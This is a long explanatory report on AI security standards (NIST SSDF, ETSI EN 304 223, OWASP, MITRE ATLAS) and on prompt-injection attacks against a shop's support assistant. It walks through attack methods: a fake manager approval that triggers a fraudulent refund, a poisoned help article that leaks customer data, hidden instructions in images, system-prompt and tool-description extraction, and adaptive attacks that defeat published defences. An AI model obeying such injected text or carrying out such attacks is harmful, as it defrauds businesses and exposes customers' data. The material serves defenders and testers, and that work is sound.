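In June 2025, an executive order directed NIST to update the base framework, with particular attention to the secure and reliable delivery of software. The draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 December, adds two practices with seven tasks in total.

PO.6 covers continuous improvement. Companies should update their development environments as threats change, look for tools and techniques that prevent errors, and improve how they respond to vulnerabilities. Suggested steps include adopting programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw and revisiting old decisions, especially those where the company chose some other mitigation over fixing the software.

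PS.4 is about updates that don't break things. A company should test every release thoroughly, send it to a few customers before the rest, and be able to roll it back. The systems that deliver updates should keep working under heavy load, and preferably customers should control when an update reaches them. The draft also warns that an attacker must not be able to use rollback to restore a version with known vulnerabilities.

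PS.4 deals with software packages, but the same problem arises with a rented model. The producer can replace the model behind an application overnight, and an assistant that passed its tests may then behave differently. A team can also apply the practice to its own changes by trying a new system prompt on a small share of conversations and keeping the old one ready to restore.

The draft leaves the AI tasks in the separate profile, so teams will need both documents. At least one of the new suggestions also fits language models badly. Booth and colleagues recommend that interfaces use well-structured input formats that are easy to validate. These suit an order form, but a support assistant is meant to let customers write whatever they like.

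In slides about the update, NIST promised the final version by 31 March 2026, but version 1.1 was still the final one when NIST updated the project page on 13 April. Anyone citing the SSDF in a contract should check which version is current and state its number there.

### From joint guidelines to a European standard

ETSI's standard draws on a different source: the guidelines for secure AI system development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with partner agencies in other countries in November 2023. The guidelines are mainly for companies that build on a model hosted by someone else, and they are organized by the stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

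The UK government built on these guidelines in its voluntary AI cyber security code of practice, published in January 2025. The code added a stage for the end of a system's life and organised its provisions under 13 principles. The government also commissioned a security architect, John Sotiropoulos, to write a guide to following it. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the code as the basis for a planned ETSI specification.

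ETSI published that specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. The text still reflects the documents it is based on, citing the 2023 guidelines under seven of the 13 principles and referring to "the voluntary Code" in its definition of end-users.

The main change along the way was to the document's standing. Following a European Standard is also voluntary, but national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt this one and withdraw any conflicting national standard. A buyer in one country can therefore cite EN 304 223 in a contract with a supplier in another, and both will be working from the same text.

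### What ETSI requires

The requirements in ETSI's standard take up only six pages. ETSI sorts the 13 principles into five phases: four in design, five in development, one in deployment, two in maintenance and one in end of life. The standard applies to AI intended for deployment, and ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems only for research.

For most principles, ETSI names the groups mainly responsible. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy and maintain it. Data custodians are responsible for any data the system needs to work, including the help articles that NIST's profile does not cover. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and affected entities are people and other technologies it affects only indirectly. End-users and affected entities have few duties, and most provisions that mention them cover how developers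 or operators should inform or support them.

In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The standard doesn't use "must", which ETSI's drafting rules forbid outside direct quotations. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 contain only a "should". A company can skip a recommendation and still claim to meet the standard, so a buyer should check which recommendations the company has skipped.

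#### Threats and permissions

Developers and operators have to analyse the threats to their systems, manage the risks, and repeat both steps whenever they add or change a setting. Developers also have to deal with the risk from functions the application doesn't need. ETSI gives the example of a model that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one.

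ETSI recommends that threat models include attacks specific to AI, and gives three examples: data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers), and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data). All three concern training data. The introduction cites indirect prompt injection as a reason AI needs special attention, but the list omits it, so a team that considered only these examples would miss attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in an email.

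Under another provision, however, developers and operators "shall" ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, a term ETSI defines broadly enough to include prompt injection. Because any model's resistance is limited, this requirement makes sense only if it applies to the whole system. ETSI seems to accept this, since it warns that AI systems will carry higher risk even after a team has applied its controls.

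The provision on permissions is the most useful one for limiting damage. If an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, the team must assess the risk of the AI system's permissions there and grant only those it needs to function. This makes least privilege a requirement, and it applies directly to a refund tool.

ETSI only recommends that teams make human oversight possible, but it requires a team that relies on oversight to control a risk to design, build and verify technical measures that make it work. An approval button that staff click without seeing the order they are approving would be hard to defend under this requirement.

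#### Suppliers and models from outside

Before using an external component, a team has to assess its AI-specific risks and check its origin as part of the normal development process. If an operator chooses a model that is poorly documented or poorly secured, it has to justify the choice in writing, for example on the grounds that no other supplier existed. It also has to assess the risks, add controls to compensate, and share the written justification with end-users. The duty to share it is unusually demanding, because few companies would want to tell customers that they chose a poorly documented model.

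Teams have to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, even if the supplier has published test results. Developers who pass model components to others have to publish cryptographic hashes so that recipients can check that the files are authentic.

Operators must tell end-users before updating a model. A company that rents its model from a developer can do this only if it knows about the change in advance. ETSI requires developers to notify operators of security updates, but it only recommends that they help operators evaluate other model changes, for example by offering early access or keeping numbered versions available. The operator therefore depends partly on help that the developer isn't required to give. The safest course is to write advance notice into the contract.

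#### Records of prompts and data

Developers have to keep an audit trail for the system that covers how they operate and manage its models, datasets and prompts. The log of changes to system prompts, mentioned earlier, is only recommended. These provisions seem inconsistent, because it is hard to see how a trail could cover the management of prompts without showing when they changed. Keeping the log takes little effort, since version-control software, which most programmers already use for code, does it automatically.

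Developers have to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI explains that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers later report that someone poisoned a certain website in a certain week, the developer can check whether its model was trained on those pages.

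#### Testing and launch

Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must run their own tests before deployment, with the developers' support. Using independent testers with relevant skills and sharing the developers' results with the operator are only recommended. Making the sharing optional weakens the operator's tests, because a team that knows where a model has failed before can test those areas first.

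Developers and operators need a plan for handling incidents and another for recovery, and they have to test both. They also have to publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability.

The deployment phase is mainly about communication. Operators have to tell end-users where and how the system will use, access and store their data, and explain the system's limitations and how it might fail. They are also advised to help users contain the damage from a security incident.

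#### Monitoring and disposal

The standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs for attacks, unexpected behaviour or gradual changes. An operator could technically meet the standard even if nobody read the logs until after a theft, when it is too late to act on the early, failed attempts.

Developers have to provide security updates where possible and have a fallback plan for when they can't, and operators have to pass the updates on to users. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model, with new security tests.

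ETSI requires a team that shuts down a model or system to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. A team that transfers a model or its training data to someone else must also involve the custodians and dispose of these assets securely. These requirements are meant to stop security problems from spreading from one AI system to another. In a language-model application, the material to delete would reasonably include the system prompt, the vector store and any saved conversations.

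### Where the two documents differ

The table treats the SSDF and its AI profile as one body of advice. "Required" means that ETSI uses "shall".

| Phase | Subject | NIST | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Threat modelling | High priority, with AI-specific examples such as stolen weights and hostile prompts | Required; AI-specific attacks recommended |
| Design | The AI's permissions in other systems | No AI-specific advice | Required: only what the system needs |
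| Development | Coding and build tools | Detailed practices | Training in secure coding required; no advice on build tools |
| Development | Model weights | Detailed: separate storage, indirect access, signatures | Proportionate protection required if the weights could be confidential |
| Development | Training data | Check for poisoning before use; record provenance | Checks required; record of public sources required |
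| Development | System prompts | Not mentioned | Audit trail required; log of changes recommended |
| Development | Testing | High priority; retest after retraining or new data | Required before release and again before deployment |
| Deployment | Information for end-users | Out of scope | Required |
| Maintenance | Monitoring of the live system | Operation out of scope, but advice to log and analyse inputs and outputs | Logging required; analysis recommended |
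| Maintenance | Updates | Staged release and rollback, in the 1.2 draft only | Security updates required where possible |
| Maintenance | Causes of vulnerabilities | Four tasks on finding them and preventing repeats | No provision |
| End of life | Deletion of data and configuration | No provision | Required |

NIST's guidance is more useful to a company that trains models, especially on weights and data. ETSI's standard covers more of the problems a company faces when it builds an application on a rented model, including permissions and system prompts. That company can also use the SSDF for the ordinary code around the model, which ETSI covers in little detail.

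In May 2025, ETSI published a companion guide to the standard, with examples of how to meet its provisions. The standard also refers to another document, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system conforms. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary on a software-quality website, lists a report on applying the standard to generative AI as forthcoming.

Neither NIST nor ETSI specifies how many times a team should try an attack in a security test, or how often the attack may succeed before the team has to change the design. A team could therefore test a malicious email 20 times, see no harm, and record a pass, even though 20 runs are far too few to catch an attack that rarely works, as the earlier example showed. The team has to set the number of attempts itself, based on how often an attacker could try and how much harm each success would do.

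## How do risk lists and attack databases divide a language-model system?

Teams commonly choose which attacks to try by consulting OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, MITRE's ATLAS database and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. OWASP sorts by risk to the application, MITRE by the steps an attacker takes, and NIST by what attackers want, what access they have and when they attack. None of them is organized by component, so whoever maintains the refund tool or the help articles has to work out which entries apply.

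### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its risk list on 3 August 2026. It ranked the risks mainly by a vote among practitioners and adjusted the order using incident records. The definitions below draw on Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI applications, and on Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The last column lists the parts of the support assistant that each risk affects, with the most affected part first.

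| Entry | What goes wrong | Components |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Prompts and hidden context; document stores and memory; tool results |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application exposes confidential data through a channel nobody authorised | Outputs; document stores and memory; training data; tools; logs |
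| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The application lets faulty or manipulated model output cause damaging actions | Tools |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | A model, dataset, adapter or platform from outside is compromised, or is not what it claims to be | Model files, libraries and servers; training data; tools |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts data or a model so that it produces harmful behaviour | Training data, document stores and memory; model files |
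| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model slows the service, runs up the bill or lets someone clone the model | Servers; the model; tools |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output is credible enough for a person or program to act on | Outputs; document stores |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts or works out instructions and other operational context that users should not see | Prompts and hidden context |
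| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search let someone steer its results or learn about other people's documents | Document stores and memory |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | Outputs; the tools and programs that receive them |

Sources differ on the order of the list. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts unbounded consumption last and output handling sixth, but the article's text puts output handling tenth. The order above matches the summary that SC Media produced in partnership with the OWASP project. DeepStrike, a security-testing company, found that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026.

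The numbers also need a year, because their meanings change. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. A customer who sees "LLM06: passed" in a supplier's old test report could wrongly assume that spending limits were tested.

The entries overlap because they are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection and poisoning are methods of attack. Excessive agency and improper output handling are design flaws, which may do no harm until the model misbehaves. Sensitive information disclosure is an outcome, and an employee can cause it without any attacker by putting the wrong file in the document store. One incident can therefore fit several entries, so anyone counting incidents has to decide which entry to record.

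OWASP does separate some risks. If the assistant tells a customer that refunds take 60 days when the policy promises 14, that is misinformation. If its HTML reply contains a harmful script and the shop sends it unchecked, that is improper output handling, even if every sentence in the reply is true. The vector entry covers attacks on the search itself. Respan points out that many of these attacks work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions.

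Earlier editions of the OWASP list matched the system's components a little more closely. The 2023 edition had an entry for insecure plugins, which are packaged tools. OWASP has since split that entry between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where it came from. It also moved model theft from its own entry into unbounded consumption. That category fits a thief who copies a model's behaviour by sending it thousands of queries, but it fits poorly when an intruder copies the weights file from a server, since that takes no queries.

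### Why "system prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure"

The 2025 list had an entry called System Prompt Leakage, a name that suggested only attacks that get the model to repeat its standing instructions. The renamed 2026 entry covers all hidden context, including tool descriptions and policy text that the application retrieves.

It also covers inference and reconstruction. Suppose a customer asks for refunds of £40, £50 and £60, and the assistant passes only the last one to a human. The customer can now guess that the limit is between £50 and £60, although the assistant never quoted its instructions. A filter that blocks replies containing the system prompt's exact words would miss this.

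Invicti describes exposure of the system prompt as an amplifier of other risks, so its severity depends on how much the leaked text helps an attacker. A leaked payment password could help an attacker much more than a leaked greeting, and would also count as sensitive information disclosure.

OWASP advises assuming that attackers can discover all of the hidden context. According to SC Media, this means keeping passwords and access tokens out of it and never relying on it alone to enforce permissions. The broader entry is an improvement because it focuses on limiting what depends on the context staying secret, rather than on keeping it secret.

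### When the model becomes an actor

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The 2026 LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application. The agentic list applies when the model can act, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to affect other systems.

Mend.io, another security vendor, turns this into three questions for each AI component. Can it call tools or other systems? Does it carry anything over from one session to the next? What can it write to, and what depends on that? The support assistant has no memory between conversations, but it can call a refund tool that moves money, so the shop should use both lists. The LLM list would cover a simpler chatbot that only answered questions from the help articles.

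The component and agentic lists overlap. Excessive agency ranks third on the component list, yet a model can hardly have it unless its output triggers actions. OWASP cross-references the agentic list in that entry and advises teams to read both lists because many real incidents are hard to assign to just one.

The agentic entries have their own numbers, ASI01 to ASI10:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
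3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Several of these entries restate an LLM risk for a system that can take actions. Goal hijack, for instance, is largely the effect of prompt injection on an agent. The entries on communication between agents and cascading failures have no close equivalent on the LLM list because they require several connected systems.

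CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* compares the defences for each list. It prioritises input checks, output handling and data governance for LLM applications, and identity, least privilege, permission to use tools, and containment for agents. The evidence to collect also differs. A log of prompts and replies might show the assistant confirming a refund, while only the record of tool calls would show that the money went to the wrong card.

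### ATLAS, a database of what attackers do

MITRE built ATLAS with Microsoft and other contributors, and modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older database of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both group attacks by tactic, the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques, which are methods for achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques for particular variants. ATLAS also lists mitigations, and each of its case studies traces the techniques used in one attack from start to finish.

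CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a case from 2020, before LLM applications were common. Microsoft's own attack team targeted an internal model that decided who could have cloud computing resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, then searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly. When the team used those inputs on the real model, the model approved requests it should have refused.

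The case shows why ATLAS includes two tactics that ATT&CK lacks. AI Model Access covers getting to the model, either by querying it or by obtaining its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building the copy. The other 14 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an attacker who wants to reach an AI system still has to steal passwords and move through a network.

Published totals for ATLAS vary, partly because some include sub-techniques, which MITRE counts separately. In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Including sub-techniques raises the technique count to about 170. EC-Council, a training organisation, cites MITRE for a total of 170 and calls them all techniques. It also lists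 35 mitigations.

By the same counting method, ATLAS grew from 112 techniques and sub-techniques to about 170 in eight months. Much of the new material concerns LLMs and agents. The September 2025 release added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, discovering its tools and using those tools to send data out. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now issues updates monthly, so a team that maps its defences to ATLAS should record which release it used.

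MITRE has also labelled each technique with its maturity since September 2025:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack by testers) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Users can filter the database by these labels, which helps a small team decide where to start. The labels don't measure how common or harmful a technique is. One known incident is enough for "realized", and a technique can stay at "demonstrated" because its victims never noticed or never told anyone. The 57 case studies are not all criminal attacks on AI systems, since the Microsoft one records an exercise.

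### NIST's attack taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), gives researchers and standards writers common terms for attacks. The 2025 edition separates predictive AI from generative AI, which includes LLMs, and then sorts attacks by three main properties.

The first is the attacker's goal. For generative AI, NIST distinguishes four:

- **Availability breakdown:** stopping other people from using the system, or making it too slow or unreliable to be useful.
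- **Integrity violation:** making the system behave as the attacker wants, for example by approving a false refund.
- **Privacy compromise:** obtaining restricted information about the training data, the model or the people whose data the system can reach. Membership inference, which ETSI recommends including in threat models, belongs here.
- **Misuse enablement:** getting around limits that the model's owner set on its use, for instance to obtain help with malware.

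NIST also classifies attacks by what the attacker can access. With query access, attackers can send the model input and see its answers, as any customer can. With resource control, they can change documents or web pages that the model will read while running. Training data control lets them add or alter training examples, and model control lets them change the model's weights.

The last property is the stage, which can be training or deployment. Training includes the original training and later fine-tuning. Deployment covers everything after that, including when the application retrieves documents. For a company that rents its model, the stage often determines who can fix the problem. Only the model producer can retrain a model with poisoned weights, but the shop can quickly correct its own help articles.

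### One incident in three vocabularies

Suppose the shop scans incoming emails for malicious instructions but trusts its own help articles. An attacker obtains a staff password that opens the article editor but gives no access to orders. They edit the article on damaged goods, adding a passage instructing the assistant to look up someone else's order and include the details in its reply. Then they email the shop about a cracked kettle. The assistant retrieves the article, follows the passage and sends the attacker another customer's name, address and purchases. It can do this because the order search accepts any order number.

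ATLAS calls retrieval RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation. The table shows how each document would label the steps.

| What the attacker does | OWASP's LLM list | ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns that the assistant reads the help articles | No entry | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | No category |
| Logs in with a staff password | No entry | Valid Accounts | No category |
| Alters the article | Data and Model Poisoning | RAG Poisoning | Resource control |
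| Sends an email that makes the model read and obey the article | Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Query access; indirect prompt injection during deployment |
| Gets the assistant to open another customer's order | Excessive Agency | AI Agent Tool Invocation | No separate category |
| Receives the record | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM Data Leakage | Privacy compromise |

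OWASP's labels are the most useful for repairing the application. The "excessive agency" label identifies the order search as a problem, and limiting that search to the customer who wrote in would have prevented the leak whatever the article contained. On the agentic list, the altered article would come under memory and context poisoning. But a list of risks doesn't show the order of steps in an attack, and the LLM list includes neither the attacker's research nor the stolen password. A team using only that list might fix the order search and leave the editor open to anyone with the password.

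ATLAS fills those gaps. According to *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* in MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, attackers can identify the documents a system uses by reading public documentation or questioning the system. Each later step gives the shop another chance to notice signs of the attack, such as a login from an unfamiliar place, an unexpected edit, or a search for an order number that wasn't in the customer's email.

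The database covers the flaw that made the theft possible less directly, because it catalogues attackers' actions, and an order search that accepts any number is a flaw in the system. A team would have to look for the remedy among the mitigations, and some attacks have no mitigation linked to them. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS data, for example, RAG Poisoning is labelled "demonstrated" but has no mitigation attached.

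Several MITRE D3FEND techniques sound alike, so choosing one takes some care, and two analysts could reasonably file the same incident under different techniques. *RAG Poisoning* covers malicious content in data that a retrieval system indexes, so it fits the altered article. If the assistant had instead called a tool to fetch the article, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* would fit better. *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers text written to influence the system's user, such as a false refund policy meant to mislead customers.

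The word "poisoning" also means different things in different documents. OWASP and MITRE use it for the altered article, but NIST generally treats data poisoning as an attack on training and would class this incident as indirect prompt injection. The difference affects the response, because deleting the passage and restoring the article ends this attack without retraining the model.

NIST's categories leave out the password and the careless order search, so they would make a poor list of things to fix. They are more useful for planning a test, because the team has to state what access the attacker has. Testers given only an ordinary customer's email address have query access but no resource control, so they could send the assistant thousands of emails and never discover what happens when someone changes a help article.

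## How are prompts and hidden instructions attacked?

A customer can attack the support assistant by emailing it, and an intruder can do so by editing the help articles it reads. Both exploit the model's inability to separate instructions from data. The attack is a direct prompt injection if the user types the hostile text, and an indirect prompt injection if the model encounters the text in other material, such as a web page, a stored document or the result of a tool call.

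### From hostile text to a changed action

Suppose a fraudster buys a £30 kettle and emails the assistant to complain about it. Below the complaint, they claim that a manager has approved a £300 refund to a different card, and they format this claim like a note from the shop's systems. The application can't tell the fake note from the complaint, so it copies both into the context window along with the system prompt and tool descriptions.

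The model then predicts its reply one token at a time. The refund limit in the system prompt makes a refusal more likely. The fake approval makes a £300 refund more likely, because producers train models to be helpful and a helpful assistant usually goes along with a manager's decision. If the fake approval has the stronger effect, the model writes a call to the refund tool with the fraudster's amount and card. Ordinary code reads the call and pays the refund, unless it makes its own check. The attack crashes no program and needs no stolen password, and the log shows a properly formed refund.

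In an indirect injection, the fraudster types the hostile passage into an order's delivery note. A week later, a member of staff asks the assistant to summarise the week's problem orders. The application loads those records, including the note, into the model's context window. The model is working with the staff member's access, which covers every customer, and the passage could make it look up a stranger's address or leave the fraudster's orders out of the summary. The staff member never sees the note. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, didn't even require the victim to do anything.

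Whether an injection counts as direct depends on whom the application serves. The kettle email is direct because the customer is the assistant's user. If a manager had an assistant sort the inbox, the same email would be indirect. Models resist direct attacks much better than indirect ones, so the distinction matters when reading test results.

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. In 2023 Kai Greshake and co-authors described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Instructions hidden in the page made the assistant try to coax personal details out of the user. Assistants could do little then beyond searching and replying, but agents now send emails and move money, so the same attack can do much more harm.

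Some hostile passages work far better than others. One common trick is to tell an agent that it has already finished the user's task, so that it starts on the attacker's. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, warns of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. The user's wording also matters. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences, found that attacks were considerably more successful when the user's request was vague. If a manager asks an assistant to "deal with" an email, for example, almost anything in the email could pass for part of the job.

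### Instructions in pictures and sound

Many models accept pictures as well as text. Software converts each picture into numbers, which the model processes alongside the numbers that represent words. Producers train these models to read writing in photographs, which helps when a customer sends a picture of a label. But if an attacker emails a photo of a cracked kettle with an instruction written on a card beside it, the instruction works as if it were in the email's text, and a filter that scans only that text will miss it.

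Attackers can also hide the writing from people, either by using pale grey letters on white or by arranging the pixels so that words appear only when the application shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts. A more technical method uses no writing. The attacker adjusts the pixels of an ordinary photo by tiny amounts, keeping the changes that make a chosen response more likely. A photo of a kettle, for example, still looks like a kettle. This is easiest for someone who has the model's weights and can calculate which changes help. Attackers can use similar tricks with sound, such as hiding quiet speech under music.

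Invicti says injection through images, audio and video is increasingly viable and mostly undefended. The easiest defence is to refuse formats the application doesn't need, which fits ETSI's requirement to deal with the risk from unused functions. A shop that needs photos of damage could use a separate model, with no tools, to answer a fixed question about each photo, such as whether the kettle is cracked. An attacker's photo could still produce a false "yes", but the attacker couldn't use it to choose the refund or the card.

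### What leaks from the hidden context

Some attackers want to read the developer's instructions before they try to override them. They might ask the assistant to repeat, translate or summarise its instructions, and collect the pieces over several conversations. Even the largest AI companies' prompts leak. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi links to a copy of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is about 950,000 characters long.

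Tool descriptions can be more useful to an attacker than the system prompt. A description gives the tool's name, what it does, and which fields the model has to fill in. Suppose the refund tool has an optional field for a different card, which the shop added for customers whose old card has expired. An outsider might never think of this field, but a fraudster who has read the description knows its name and can write an injection that asks for exactly the right call.

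If the fraudster knows which model the shop rents, they can also rehearse the attack. They can rent the same model, paste in the leaked prompt and tool descriptions, and try thousands of variations on their own copy of the assistant. None of these attempts would appear in the shop's log of failed tool calls, and the first hostile email the shop received might be the one that worked. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports that attackers increasingly map an application's logic, tool descriptions and safeguards before they attack, and advises detecting this probing early. Akamai, which published the article, sells a product that does this, but the advice is sound because the shop has much less to detect once an attacker has enough to build a copy.

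In the worst cases, which OWASP rates critical, the leaked text helps an attacker run code on a server or extract data in bulk, according to Invicti. Developers can limit the harm by keeping sensitive information out of the model's context window. For instance, the payment system's password can stay in the code that carries out refunds, since the model never needs to see it.

Applications should enforce access rules in code, not only in the system prompt. If only the system prompt reserves wholesale prices for staff, a customer may get them by claiming to be staff. If the database checks the person's login instead, an attacker who extracts the system prompt may learn that the rule exists, but that won't help them bypass it.

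### Training models to rank instructions

Model producers try to make the model itself resist injections. They rank the sources of text, typically with their own rules at the top, followed by the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, and finally documents and tool results. They train the model on conversations where these sources conflict and reward responses that follow the higher-ranked one. The trained model tends strongly to follow this ranking, but no software enforces it.

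In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack other models automatically and then used in training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's benchmark for direct injection as GPT-5.5, the company's best model four months earlier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites an August update in which GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average.

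Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) covers an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

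Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks already worked on the original model. But training on the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think PISmith kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist little else.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of trick and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks with planted injections. The training did not make the agent less useful, since the hardened Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of its tasks when not under attack, compared with 61.86% before.

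### Filters and markers

An input classifier is a second, usually smaller model that estimates how likely incoming text is to contain an injection. The application blocks text that scores above a threshold. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes guardrails, the general term for such protective layers, as the most common defence but an insufficient one. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in more ways than a filter can list.

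Blocking also removes whatever else the text contained. In tests described by Help Net Security, the classifier PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks of one type on Qwen3-4B than PIPETTE did. But the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of the users' real tasks, because PromptGuard discarded emails and documents the agent needed.

When hostile emails are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose one email in 1,000 is hostile, and the classifier catches 90% of hostile emails but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 emails, it would flag about 11, and about ten of those would come from honest customers. The shop could send flagged emails to a person instead of deleting them, which would avoid losing those customers but add work.

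Marking labels the text without removing it. The application might wrap an email in tags or put an unusual character between all its words, and the system prompt includes an instruction never to follow commands in text marked that way. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that such methods cut the success rate of their test attacks from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on the model's ordinary work. Marking takes so little effort to add that most applications should use it. But it depends on the model following the instruction about the markers, and a persuasive enough passage can override that instruction.

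### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Some designs assume that hostile text will manipulate any model that reads it, so they prevent that model from controlling what the application does next. David C cites CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach.

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the trusted user's request and turns it into a short program. If a manager asks the assistant to send Anna the address from the courier's last email, the program's steps are to find the email, extract the address, and send it to Anna. The second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against security rules. A hostile email could supply a false address, but it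 couldn't add a step or change the recipient.

In the 2025 paper, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point drop is modest in exchange for a guaranteed limit on which actions an injection can trigger. The guarantee doesn't cover what the text says, so a hostile document can still distort its own summary.

CaMeL also needs a trusted request to plan from. The kettle email is both the request and the untrusted text, so the shop's developers would have to write the plan themselves. A 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which David C also recommends, describes several simpler patterns that suit such cases. In one, the model only picks an action from a fixed menu and never reads the result. The support assistant could sort each email into "refund", "late delivery" or "other", and ordinary code would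 handle the rest. In another pattern, a separate model call reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed format. If a recruiter used this pattern, a hostile CV could raise its own score but couldn't change any other candidate's.

These patterns make an assistant less flexible. For example, an assistant limited to three options can't fully handle a customer's email that mentions a cracked kettle, a missing lid and a change of address.

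### When the attacker knows the defence

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacks are older than the defence. Static tests use a fixed collection of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows how the defence works, sees what fails and changes the attack, as real attackers can.

Defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist hostile text have done badly in adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how researchers adaptively attacked twelve published defences of this kind, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve. The paper concludes that injection in an agent with tools is an authorisation problem, which means deciding whether the agent may take an action rather than whether some text looks suspicious.

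*AutoDojo* tested ten defences with attacks that another language model rewrote to get past them. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, had blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks got through. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models might have resisted more of them, but the rise from zero to 28% comes from the change in attacks. Some defences remained effective, particularly those that restrict the system around the model.

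The evidence for restrictive designs is still thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that the published results for these designs also come mostly from attacks that predate the designs. An attacker who knew the rules could look for a harmful action that they allow. The logic of the designs gives good reason for confidence, but only to the extent that the rules are correct.

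PIPETTE's results show that persistence can help attackers get past even a good defence. Attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots on the three models tested this way.

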